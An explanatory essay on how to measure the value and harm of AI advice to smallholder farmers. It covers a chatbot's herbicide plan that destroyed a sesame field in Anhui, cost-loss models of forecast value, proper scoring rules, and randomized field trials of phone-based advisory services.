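# Measuring the value and harm of AI advice to people whose livelihoods depend on it

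## Who acts on AI advice, and what a wrong answer costs them

An AI advisory system is any AI service whose output a person may act on, such as a rain forecast sent by text message, a chatbot that answers questions about fertiliser, or an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. Governments, charities and companies now offer these services to smallholder farmers, who work small plots and often live off them, and to the owners of very small businesses. Supporters see a cheap way to supply expertise where human experts are scarce. It is hard to tell whether a given system helps its users, partly because the people who most need advice are often the least able to spot a bad answer or bear the consequences. Decision theorists, development economists, machine-learning researchers and lawyers each judge this differently. Most of the evidence comes from farming, including a well-documented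 failure.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, from Chuzhou in the eastern Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app how to clear the weeds and insects from his sesame. He had used the app for more than a year, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news portal's reprint of a Litchi News report. He half doubted it at first, but its answers on when to spray and fertilise had served him well, and by that summer he followed it completely.

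Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that Wu first asked the app about weeds in his rice paddy. He then asked how to deal with weeds and pests in his sesame in one go, and added that he wanted to spray by drone. The app gave him a complete aerial spraying plan with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field. The next day, the sesame seedlings were dying faster than the weeds.

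The damage came from fomesafen, which farmers use against broadleaf weeds in soybeans. Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. Technicians told reporters that some other crops can tolerate the chemical if the farmer aims it at the weeds, but that spraying it over an entire field kills the crop. When Wu went back to the app and asked what had gone wrong, the reply named fomesafen, so the software could evidently produce the relevant fact when a question pointed to it.

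Small type at the top of the chat window read, in translation, "AI-generated content may contain errors; please verify." Wu said he had never noticed it, and that one word of caution alongside the plan would have stopped him. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* reported an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan, just over 20,000 US dollars.

The field measured 150 mu, a Chinese unit of area, which is 10 hectares or about 25 acres. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* mistakes mu for acres, making the field six times its actual size. One post, 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), from the account of a television channel in Guizhou province, named the chatbot as Doubao. The original report names no product, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody has publicly confirmed which product or model Wu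 used. The company's customer service told reporters that its software had no knowledge base of its own and assembled its answers from public web pages.

### The systems and their reach

The largest advisory systems send messages to people who never asked a question. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. The Press Information Bureau, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), put the audience at more than 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts were probabilities that combined two AI weather models with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. The University of Chicago (2025), which worked with the ministry, says they went out four weeks before the rains. In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly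 about land preparation, sowing time, and choice of crops and inputs. Those figures measure the forecasts' influence, but not their accuracy or whether the changes were profitable.

With a chatbot, the farmer starts the exchange. FarmerChat, built by the non-profit Digital Green, had reached more than 1.6 million farmers by June 2026 and given them over 8 million answers, about five per farmer, in 16 languages across six countries, according to Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*. More than a million of the users are in India. A farmer speaks, types or sends a photo, and language models compose an answer using material vetted by experts, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Local agronomists and vets regularly review the answers and feed corrections back. Much of the enthusiasm for the service comes from its low cost,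 which Digital Green puts at 33 rupees per farmer per year, against as much as 3,300 for advice in person.

FarmerChat is one of several AI services for farmers. iSDA's Virtual Agronomist works over WhatsApp and covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. India's Kisan e-Mitra had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, but it covers government schemes, so a wrong answer is more likely to make a farmer miss a payment than lose a crop. In February 2026 India also launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a national service that gives crop, weather and price advice through an app, a website, a voice chatbot and a helpline. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, estimates that India has 110 million landowning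 farmers, so the larger number in its title is best read as a claim about potential reach.

Another group of AI tools diagnoses pests from photos. India's National Pest Surveillance System, for example, identifies more than 432 pest species on 66 crops. Over 10,000 extension workers use it. These are public or non-profit staff who advise farmers, so many of its answers go through a trained person before anyone acts on them.

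Wu's app was unlike any of these. It was a chatbot with no farming library and no agronomist reviewing its answers. Nobody counts how many farmers use this kind of chatbot as Wu did.

Most of the purpose-built services run on ordinary phones, and some don't need a smartphone. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls such low-cost tools "small AI" and argues that they can give millions of people access to scarce expertise by text message and voice call. It adds that importing a tool is not enough, because one trained in high-income countries may give recommendations that do not fit local conditions.

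### The vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is a person who cannot easily check the advice, has few alternatives to it and cannot absorb the loss if it is wrong.

AI advice is hard to check when the only way to test it is to act on it. Suppose a maize grower sends an AI a photo of a streaked leaf, and it names a fungus as the cause. She has no laboratory within reach, and her neighbours have never seen the streaks. She can buy the fungicide and wait, but if the plants die, she may still not know whether the diagnosis was wrong or the treatment came too late.

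The Rockefeller Foundation, which supports FarmerChat, says that in many regions of one country, a single public extension worker may serve more than 5,000 farmers. Working 250 days a year, that person would need to see 20 farmers a day to meet each of them once a year. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that 87 percent of the FarmerChat users in a survey of 450 in Kenya said they had no good alternative to it.

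How well people can absorb a loss depends on their savings, insurance and debt. A farmer who borrows for seed, sows on a forecast of steady rain and loses the seedlings to a dry fortnight must find money for more seed while still owing the first loan. A neighbour who makes the same mistake but has savings can use them to replant.

Wu only partly fits this definition. Anhui runs a public farm hotline, 12316, whose specialists answer questions about pesticides, and township stations have staff who visit fields. Pesticide dealers near him knew fomesafen as a soybean herbicide. Since the damage showed within a day, spraying a single strip first would have revealed the error with almost no loss. He had stopped using these checks after a year of good answers, which left him more vulnerable to a wrong one than when he started.

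### From question to loss

A farmer asks a question, gets an answer, decides how far to believe it, and acts. The action has an outcome, and someone keeps the gain or bears the loss. Advice can become useful or harmful at any of these steps.

The quality of the advice is limited by what the question includes. Voice and photo input let people ask for help even if they cannot read or cannot name a pest they see, and for them this may be the largest benefit. But a farmer may leave out the crop's growth stage, the soil or last year's herbicide, and unless the system asks about them, its answer will rest on guesses. Wu did mention his drone, which was the most dangerous detail in the conversation because a drone sprays crop and weed alike.

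An answer can be right, wrong, or right for a different field. Nobody blamed the other three products in Wu's plan, but an answer that is three-quarters sound can still destroy the crop. A score that averages over the parts of an answer may therefore miss what matters most to the person who follows it.

Advice has an effect only if people believe it, so even a correct forecast does not help a farmer who ignores it. Precision Development (2025), the non-profit that led the design of the monsoon messages, reports that Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops in 2025 because the message gave him confidence that the season would be long enough. People can also believe advice too readily. In the Kenyan survey, 99 percent of users called FarmerChat's recommendations trustworthy, and trust that is nearly unanimous cannot depend on whether an answer is good or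 bad.

Experience corrects this slowly. Suppose a chatbot gives a crop-killing answer once in every thousand questions. A farmer who asks it 300 questions has about a 74 percent chance of never getting one (0.999^300). Even at one in a hundred, about 5 percent of such farmers would never get one. These rates are invented, since nobody has published the true rate for the software Wu used, but the same calculation applies to any rare error. One farmer's good year is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low, and a service that gives a million answers at one in a thousand would still give about a thousand bad ones.

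Whether people act on advice is easier to measure than whether they believe it, though surveys tend to overstate how many act. *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025) describes a survey in Kenya that tried to reduce this problem. 60 Decibels, a firm that interviews the customers of social enterprises, phoned farmers drawn at random from a list, supplied by Digital Green, of people who had used the chatbot FarmerChat since January 2025. Interviewers asked each farmer about their last three queries without reading out the chatbot's replies. The researchers then compared what the farmer described doing with what the chatbot had recommended. Of those surveyed, 66 percent said they had acted on the advice, and 80 percent of that group described something that at least partly matched it. So about half had, by their own account, done roughly what the chatbot recommended. The researchers did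 not visit the fields to check.

Rain, prices and pests also affect how a farmer fares, so a good or bad outcome doesn't by itself show whether the advice was right. In Chuzhou the cause was plain because the crop died overnight from a chemical known to kill it. When a badly chosen sowing date cuts the yield by a tenth, there is no such evidence, and the farmer may blame the weather. Some effects also last longer than a season. In its 2025 guidance (*2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*), the agriculture department of Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east (黑龙江省农业农村厅), tells farmers to keep maize, rice, potatoes, vegetables and several other crops off land for a year after a heavy dose of fomesafen. Whether Wu's soil carries that much residue is unknown.

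Finally, someone bears the result, as Wu did in Chuzhou. The company logged his complaint, and whether it owes him anything is a legal question. Elsewhere the loss may fall on a lender, an insurer or the rest of the household. Providers' figures count users, answers and languages, so they don't show these losses by themselves. For example, FarmerChat's count of answers would be the same if one of them had killed a field of crops.

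### Base rates, calibration and trials

Judging advice before crops fail requires a few ideas from statistics. The simplest is the base rate, which is how often an event happens over the long run. If the monsoon has reached a district by 20 June in 60 of the past 100 years, the base rate for that date is 60 percent. Farmers know this roughly from their own past seasons and from word of mouth. A forecast has to improve on the base rate to be worth sending. Farmers would learn nothing new from a message that put the chance at 60 percent every year.

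A forecasting service is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, it is calibrated at the 70 percent level if rain follows on about 70 percent of the occasions when it gives a 70 percent chance of rain. A farmer can take a calibrated number at face value, but calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since the message that repeats 60 percent every year would pass this test perfectly. Wu's chatbot gave no number, only a notice in small type that appeared above both the good answers and the lethal one, so the notice could not help users tell them apart.

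A randomized trial can show whether a service helps by assigning people or villages by lot to receive it or not. Simply comparing users with everyone else can mislead, because people who download a farming app may already be younger, richer or keener than their neighbours and might have had better harvests anyway. In a large enough trial, chance makes the two groups similar in these ways, so a later difference in harvests larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the service. Researchers often assign whole villages because a farmer who gets a forecast will tell the neighbours.

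Decision theorists value advice by how much better off a person is, on average, when deciding with it than without it. Development economists look for evidence that farmers randomly chosen to receive a service ended the season better off than those who were not. Machine-learning researchers ask whether the answers are right, and whether the confidence given with them matches how often they are right. Lawyers start with a farmer whose crop has died, and ask who exposed him to that risk and who must pay.

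## First view: judge advice by the decisions it improves

Measuring how much advice helps a person requires knowing what she would have done without it, what she does with it, and what each choice costs her. Meteorologists have studied this problem since the early twentieth century, because they send one message to thousands of people who use it for different things. In the best-known statement of their view, *What is a good forecast?*, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster really thinks, quality if it matches the weather that follows, and value if somebody gains by using it.

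Murphy held that forecasts have value only through their use. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), an article for users of European weather forecasts, opens with his line "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". A farmer who has already sown gains nothing from an accurate rain forecast, but a neighbour who has not may gain a good deal from a mediocre one. The same forecasting system can therefore have a different value for each user, and the cost-loss model is the standard way to calculate it.

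### When a precaution pays

Suppose a farmer must decide whether to sow with the first rains or wait until the rains have settled. If she sows early and a dry spell follows, the seedlings die and she loses 100 dollars in seed and labour. Waiting protects the seed but shortens the season, which reduces her harvest whether or not a dry spell comes. Early dry spells happen in 30 percent of years. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

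Suppose the loss is L, the cost of waiting is C, and the chance of a dry spell this year is p. Waiting always costs C. Sowing early costs L if the dry spell comes and nothing if it doesn't, an average of p × L. Waiting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than C/L. This fraction is the cost-loss ratio, and the rule is to act (here, to wait) when the probability exceeds it.

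If waiting costs the farmer 20 dollars, she should wait whenever the chance of a dry spell is above 20 percent. If her neighbour's land dries out sooner, so that waiting would cost him 50 dollars, he should wait only when the chance is above 50 percent. If both hear that the chance is 35 percent, she should wait and he should sow.

The rule also covers precautions against the advice itself. Mr Wu lost about 150,000 yuan of sesame. A test strip that took time worth 150 yuan would have had a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 percent, so it would have been worthwhile if he thought the chance of a crop-killing answer was higher than that.

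### Four outcomes and what they cost

Without a forecast, the farmer knows only the base rate, so her best plan is to do the same thing every year. Always waiting costs her C a year, while never waiting loses her 100 dollars in 30 percent of years, or 30 dollars a year on average. If C is 20 dollars, she should always wait. Meteorologists call the expense of the cheaper plan E_climate because choosing that plan requires only the long-run climate.

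Now a service starts sending her a yes/no message before sowing. It warns her in 80 percent of the years when a dry spell is coming, which is its hit rate, H. It also warns her in 20 percent of the other years, which is its false-alarm rate, F. If she follows the messages for 100 typical years, each year has one of four outcomes.

| | Dry spell comes (30 years) | No dry spell (70 years) |
|---|---|---|
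| Warning, so she waits | 24 years, C each | 14 years, C each |
| No warning, so she sows early | 6 years, L each | 56 years, no expense |

She waits in 38 years out of 100 and loses her seed in 6. Her average yearly expense with the forecast, E_forecast, is 0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 100, or 13.60 dollars. Her habit cost her 20 dollars a year, so the forecast saves her 6.40 dollars a year, which is its decision value to her.

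Whether 6.40 is a lot depends on how much any forecast could have saved. With perfect foresight she would wait in the 30 dry years and in no others, at an average expense, E_perfect, of 0.30 × 20, or 6 dollars. Relative economic value compares the actual saving with the greatest possible one:

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect)

For this farmer, V is (20 − 13.6) / (20 − 6), or 0.46, so the forecast saves her 46 percent of what a perfect one would. V is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does no better than her habit, and negative for one that costs her more to follow than to ignore.

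The same table works for advice unrelated to weather. For example, a photo app either reports a fungus or doesn't, the fungus is either present or absent, and the grower either sprays or doesn't. Computing V for the app requires its hit rate, its false-alarm rate, the base rate of the disease and the grower's costs.

### One forecast, many farmers

The value of the same forecast depends on how much waiting costs the farmer. If waiting costs $30, her expense is $17.40 with the forecast, $30 with either habit and $9 with perfect foresight, so V rises to 0.60. If waiting costs only $5, her expense is $7.90 a year with the forecast and $5 if she always waits, so V is −0.83. The forecast is as accurate as before, but if she follows it, she is worse off than if she had never received it.

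The reason is that the messages leave some uncertainty. A dry spell follows 24 of the 38 warnings (63 percent) and 6 of the 62 all-clears (9.7 percent). The farmer whose ratio is 5 percent should still wait after an all-clear, because 9.7 percent is nearly double her threshold. A farmer who would lose 80 dollars by waiting should sow even after a warning, because 63 percent is below his. The messages can improve a decision only when C lies between about 9.7 and 63 dollars. Outside that range, a farmer who knows these figures loses nothing by ignoring the service, while one who follows the messages loses money on average.

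V has its peak at a definite place, where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Write α for C/L and o for the base rate. When α is above o, the better habit is never to wait. The forecast improves on that habit through its hits, each of which saves L − C, and gives some of the gain back through false alarms, each of which wastes C. Dividing by what a perfect forecast would save gives

V = H − F × [(1 − o)/o] × [α/(1 − α)]

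The last fraction grows with α, so V falls as waiting gets dearer. When α is below o, the better habit is always to wait. The forecast now gains C from every correct all-clear and loses L − C on every miss, so

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − α)/α]

Here the last fraction shrinks as α grows, so V rises. At α = o the fractions cancel in both formulas, leaving V = H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example that is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. Weather researchers call this quantity the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant, according to CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather research body. When the ratio equals the base rate, both habits cost the same, so past seasons give the farmer no reason to prefer either and a message can add the most value.

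The formulas also show that better forecasts do not help everyone at the same rate. Katz and Murphy (1987), in *Quality/Value Relationship for Imperfect Information in the Umbrella Problem*, used the textbook case of whether to carry an umbrella to show how value changes as imperfect information improves. In the sowing example, with the false-alarm rate held at 20 percent, the farmer with a 5-dollar cost gains nothing until the service warns of just over 90 percent of dry spells. V then climbs steeply, reaching 0.80 when the service misses none. If the service instead eliminated false alarms but still missed a fifth of dry spells, V would be −0.63 for her, because a missed dry spell costs her far more than a false alarm.

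So which of two forecasts is better can depend on who uses it. Suppose a rival service warns less often, with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Switching to it would raise the yearly expense of the farmer with a 20-dollar cost from 13.60 to 16.30 dollars, but lower that of the neighbour with a 50-dollar cost from 25 to 22.75 dollars.

Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, compared forecasts for cities exposed to weather disasters. In some southern European cities, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was better for users with cheap protection because it predicted more of the events. ECMWF's AI model was better for users with more expensive protection because it raised fewer false alarms. Ranking the models by average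 accuracy would not have shown this difference.

### Why a probability serves more people than a yes or no

When advice is a yes/no message, the sender decides how high the risk must be before mentioning it. A probability lets each user make that decision herself. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that if the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold for each user is her own cost-loss ratio.

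To see the gain, suppose the service in the example sends probabilities instead. Out of 100 years, it gives a 2 percent chance of a dry spell in 42 years, 25 percent in 20, 33 percent in 18 and 90 percent in 20. The forecasts are calibrated, so dry spells occur in about 1, 5, 6 and 18 of those years, respectively. This is the same forecaster as before, since sending a warning whenever the chance was 33 percent or more would have produced exactly the yes/no messages above, with 24 hits and 14 false alarms. The probabilities keep detail that those messages left out.

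| Cost of waiting | Cheaper habit and its yearly expense | Expense, yes/no | V, yes/no | Expense, probability | V, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always wait, 5 | 7.9 | −0.83 | 3.9 | 0.31 |
| 20 | Always wait, 20 | 13.6 | 0.46 | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| 30 | Either, 30 | 17.4 | 0.60 | 17.4 | 0.60 |
| 50 | Never wait, 30 | 25.0 | 0.33 | 22.0 | 0.53 |
| 80 | Never wait, 30 | 36.4 | −1.07 | 28.0 | 0.33 |

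No farmer does worse with the probability. The farmer at 30 dollars does equally well without it, because the sender's threshold happened to suit her. The farmers at 5 and 80 dollars move from a loss to a gain, because the first can now wait at 25 percent and the second can require 90 percent.

Real forecasts show the same widening. Weather centres usually get their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs with small differences, by counting the share of runs in which the event happens. Richardson compared ECMWF's single forecast of rain five days ahead with its ensemble. The single forecast was worth up to 40 percent of a perfect one to users with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was worth more to every user and was useful to a much wider range of them.

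In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned an AI model that gave single forecasts into one that gives an ensemble. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. The gain was large where weather stations are few. For unusually warm days at about 60 West African stations, the peak V one day ahead was 0.37 for the ensemble and 0.06 for the single forecast. For wind, the advantage was smaller and faded within days, and neither version had much value by day five in West Africa.

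Users with low cost-loss ratios are probably common. Richardson collects estimates of real ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. None of these is for smallholders, but their ratio will also be low where a cheap step protects a season's income. Users with low ratios need reliable estimates of small probabilities, which are hard to produce. If the probability is the share of runs that predict an event, a 50-run ensemble can't give a value between zero and 2 percent. Richardson calculates that ensembles of several hundred runs could still bring gains for an event with a base rate of 1 percent. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, a 2026 comparison of AI and conventional weather models, found that the models struggled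 to provide value on rain and wind for users with a ratio below 0.01.

For each cost-loss ratio, researchers commonly try every probability threshold on the record and report the highest V, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for an AI system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead. But a farmer has to choose her threshold before the season, so Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) object in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* that this method overstates what users can expect. They instead set each user's threshold equal to her own ratio, which gives the same result only when the probabilities are calibrated. In their test on an Australian river, using forecasts they had already statistically corrected, the two methods gave similar results. With badly calibrated probabilities, a user who takes them at face value can lose money even if the best V in hindsight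 looks good.

### How a decision becomes a score

The same model can also be used to grade the forecaster as well as the user. Suppose waiting costs the farmer 20 dollars, and each year the forecaster pays a fine equal to her total cost that year. He believes the chance of a dry spell is 30 percent. If he announces 30 percent, she waits and his fine is 20 dollars. If he announces 10 percent, she sows early and his expected fine is 30 dollars. He cannot lower his expected fine by lying, because a farmer who acts on his true belief chooses the action with the lowest expected cost given that belief.

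A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing what he really believes. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that almost any decision problem yields one. Let a_Q be the best action for someone who believes the forecast Q, and let the score of Q be the loss that a_Q leads to, so lower is better. If the forecaster's true belief is P, announcing Q has an expected score of L(P, a_Q), and announcing P has an expected score of L(P, a_P). The second can't be higher, because a_P by definition has the smallest expected loss under P. Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the loss of some decision maker, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out.

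A score based on one farmer's decision is proper, but it can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of her threshold. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 percent could announce 90 percent and pay the same 20 dollars, because the farmer waits in either case. Rewarding the exact probability requires farmers with thresholds everywhere between 0 and 1.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, build on this idea with one elementary score for each cost-loss ratio θ. The score is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a miss, which is twice the extra expense over perfect foresight when L is 1. Averaging these scores over hypothetical users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and who all receive the same probability x, gives the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, which meteorologists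 have used since 1950. If no dry spell comes, everyone with a ratio below x took a needless precaution, and integrating 2θ from 0 to x gives x². If a dry spell does come, everyone with a ratio above x went unprotected, and integrating 2(1 − θ) from x to 1 gives (1 − x)².

Other proper scores correspond to different mixes of users. The logarithmic score, common in machine learning, gives far more weight to users with ratios close to 0 or 1, so it can disagree with the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with forecasts of solar flares. By the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts beat those from Trinity College Dublin, at 0.184 to 0.193, where lower is better. By the logarithmic score, the Korean forecasts were infinitely bad, because that score sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. The researchers recommend plotting the average elementary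 score against θ instead, which gives a Murphy curve. If one forecast's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better for every decision maker of this kind. If the curves cross, each forecast is better for some decision makers, and a single score's ranking depends on how it weights them.

Palmer and Richardson argue that a skill score averaged over all cost-loss ratios and all rainfall amounts measures a forecasting system's value to society. By their reasoning, if perfect forecasts would save the European economy 100 billion euros, a system that scores 0.2 would save 20 billion. This holds if users are spread evenly over the range of ratios, but the estimates Richardson collected are mostly near the low end. In one of his examples, ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2 percent, were worth up to about 60 percent as much as perfect forecasts to users with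 low ratios, although their Brier skill score of 0.06 looks close to useless.

### Partial protection, caution and finer choices

The model so far is crude. It assumes that the precaution always works, that the farmer has two options, and that she cares only about her average expense. Critics have objected to each assumption, and the theory can accommodate much of what they ask for.

When a precaution prevents only part of the loss, the relevant ratio is its cost divided by the loss it can prevent. If late sowing costs 20 dollars and saves 80 of the 100 dollars at risk, the ratio is 20/80, or 25 percent. Richardson shows that the formula for V holds unchanged with this ratio.

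Attitude to risk takes more work. A farmer who would struggle to replace 100 dollars may prefer to pay 20 every year, even when the chance of a dry spell is well below 20 percent. Economists describe such a person with a utility function, which converts each outcome into a number for how much it matters to her, so that each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. Laugesen and colleagues rebuilt the measure of value on this basis and called it relative utility value:

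RUV = (U_reference − U_forecast) / (U_reference − U_perfect)

Each U is the user's average utility over past occasions. On each occasion, she looks at the probabilities, chooses how much to spend on protection to maximise her expected utility, and then receives the utility of what actually happened. U_forecast uses the forecast, U_perfect uses perfect foresight, and U_reference uses whatever other information the forecast is being compared with. RUV is read like V, with 1 for perfection and 0 for no improvement over the reference. The two are equal if the loss is all or nothing, the user is risk-neutral, the forecast is yes/no, the reference is the base rate and protection is complete. Because V is a special case of RUV, one can see which of these assumptions a given result depends on.

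Caution lowers the probability at which the sowing farmer should wait. Laugesen and colleagues use the utility function −(1/A) × e^(−A × outcome), in which a larger A means more caution. If money is measured in units of L, the probability at which she should wait drops from C/L to (e^(A × C/L) − 1) / (e^A − 1). With A at 1, which they class as moderate caution, a farmer for whom waiting costs 20 dollars should wait at 13 percent instead of 20, and one for whom it costs 70 dollars should wait at 59 percent instead of 70.

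With these thresholds in the formulas for V, the yes/no message goes from harmful to useful for the 70-dollar farmer, from −0.29 to 0.13, but loses about half its value for the 20-dollar farmer, from 0.46 to 0.22. Caution pushed her towards waiting every year, so a message can improve her decisions less. If she were very cautious, with A at 5, her threshold would be about 1 percent and she should ignore the yes/no message. A service that sends only yes or no may thus do least for the most cautious people with cheap precautions, although a good probability forecast could still help them.

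Laugesen and colleagues found the same shift when they studied forecasts of the Murray River's flow up to 30 days ahead at one station in south-eastern Australia. Risk aversion moved the gains towards users with expensive precautions. It hardly changed the forecasts' value for a yes/no decision about fairly high flows, but it mattered when the decision depended on rare flows, roughly the top 2 percent, where the damage was greatest. The researchers conclude that forecasts are typically worth more to risk-averse users, but the example of the 20-dollar farmer shows that this isn't always true.

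A river manager can spend a little or a lot on protection, and a farmer can sow half her field now and half later. When the researchers modelled the decision as yes or no, users with a cost-loss ratio above 0.6 seemed to do worse with second-week forecasts than with the base rate. When they allowed for graded responses, the same forecasts had positive value. An evaluator who treated a graded decision as yes or no would have told those users to ignore a forecast that could help them. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) likewise treats V as the special case of a two-way choice and extends the method to other sets of actions and costs.

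To make these repairs, someone has to find out how damage grows with the weather, how cautious the user is and what she would otherwise have relied on. Laugesen and colleagues also concede that people often do not choose as expected utility theory prescribes. A smooth utility curve also has no threshold below which a household goes hungry.

V also averages over years as if they were independent, but a farmer who loses her seed twice running has less to fall back on the second time, and one who hears three false alarms may stop listening before a correct warning comes. Olivetti and colleagues added penalties for compounding losses and declining trust. The value of the forecasts was highly sensitive to these assumptions, which often overturned conclusions based on meteorological skill alone.

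## Second view: judge advice by field trials of those who receive it

The cost-loss model relies on estimates of a farmer's costs and habits, and assumes that she acts on advice as the theory prescribes. Development economists prefer to test advice directly, by giving it to some farmers and not others and comparing the two groups after the harvest.

Field trials need a comparison group that doesn't receive the advice because weather affects harvests too. If 1,000 rice growers sign up for a service and their yields rise 10 percent in a good year, growers without the service may have gained 10 percent as well. Nobody can observe the same farmer in the same season both with and without the advice, so trials have to compare her with similar farmers. A survey of users doesn't include this comparison. About half of the FarmerChat users whom 60 Decibels phoned in Kenya described doing roughly what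 the chatbot recommended, but some of them would have done it anyway, and the survey can't show how many.

The difference in average profit between the two groups is an estimate of decision value that reflects the farmers' actual costs, habits and misunderstandings. Strictly, the estimate applies only to that service in those villages and seasons.

### How a phone-advice trial works

A field trial begins with a list of people who could use the service. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, tested Avaaj Otalo, a phone service for cotton growers in the Indian state of Gujarat. Farmers received a recorded message every week, and could call a free line to leave a question and later hear an agronomist's answer. The researchers listed households in 40 villages that grew cotton and owned a mobile phone, and invited 30 from each village, 1,200 in all, without mentioning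 that the study involved phones. After a first survey, a scratch-card lottery gave a third of the households free access to the service, a third free access plus one training session a year, and a third neither. To check that the groups were alike, the researchers compared 1,643 characteristics they had recorded beforehand. Of these, 4.3 percent differed at the 5 percent significance level, about what chance alone would produce.

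When a lottery assigns the service to individual households, they can pass the advice on to neighbours in the comparison group, which makes the measured difference understate the service's effect. Cole and Fernando therefore asked each household to name the three people with whom it most often discussed farming. Contacts outside the study reported losing about 14 percent of their cotton to pests if none of the farmers who named them had the service, and 3.6 percentage points less if all of them did.

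Randomly assigning whole villages avoids most of this leakage. In Rwanda, the social enterprise One Acre Fund, which sells farm inputs on credit, measured the leakage by randomly choosing groups of farmers to receive texts about lime, which corrects acid soil. In some of those groups, it texted only a randomly chosen half of the members who had phones. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the members of these groups who got no texts were 0.4 percentage points more likely to buy lime than farmers in groups where nobody got any.

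Many people ignore an advice service once it starts. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that offered texts to smallholders who grew sugar cane for a large Kenyan company. About 66 percent signed up. Because those farmers may have been keener than average, the researchers compared everyone offered the texts with everyone who was not, and found that yields were 8 percent higher in the first group. Assuming the offer had no effect on farmers who did not sign up, they estimated a gain of 11.5 percent for those who did.

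Measuring the outcome is often the hardest part. Surveying farmers costs little, but someone who has received advice all season may know which answer the interviewer hopes to hear. In three of their experiments, Fabregas and colleagues avoided this problem by giving discount coupons to the treatment and control groups and having shops record who used them. The survey answers showed a larger effect on lime use than the purchase records did. In one project, farmers whose answers did not match the records were less able to name the shop, and more likely to name a seller that had not stocked lime at the time. For fertiliser, the two methods gave similar results, so researchers can't reduce all self-reported effects by a fixed amount.

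Yields are even harder to measure. The Kenyan sugar company pays by the ton, so it already had records of each plot's harvest, but most smallholder crops never cross a weighbridge. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of measuring rice yields in the Indian state of Odisha. They asked farmers about their harvests, cut and weighed small patches of the crop 1,247 times, and trained a model on those weights to predict yields from satellite images. The farmers' reports and the satellite estimates agreed when the researchers used the plot size they had measured by GPS at the start, but diverged when they used the area that farmers later said they had planted. Satellite images don't depend on farmers' memory or honesty, but they have to cover the right piece of land, and the land a smallholder plants changes from year to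 year.

### Why a small gain needs thousands of farmers

Harvests vary so much between farms that a small gain can be hard to detect. In Gujarat the average cotton yield before the trial was 695 kilograms an acre, with a standard deviation of 469. If an advisory service adds 4 percent, or 28 kilograms, researchers have to detect that gain among differences of several hundred kilograms between farms.

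The usual formula for the number of farmers needed in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / gain)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for an effect to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a gain of 4 percent, n is 15.7 × (469 / 27.8)², or about 4,500 farmers per group. Because the gain is squared, halving it to 2 percent raises the number to about 18,000. Detecting a gain of 20 percent would take about 180 per group.

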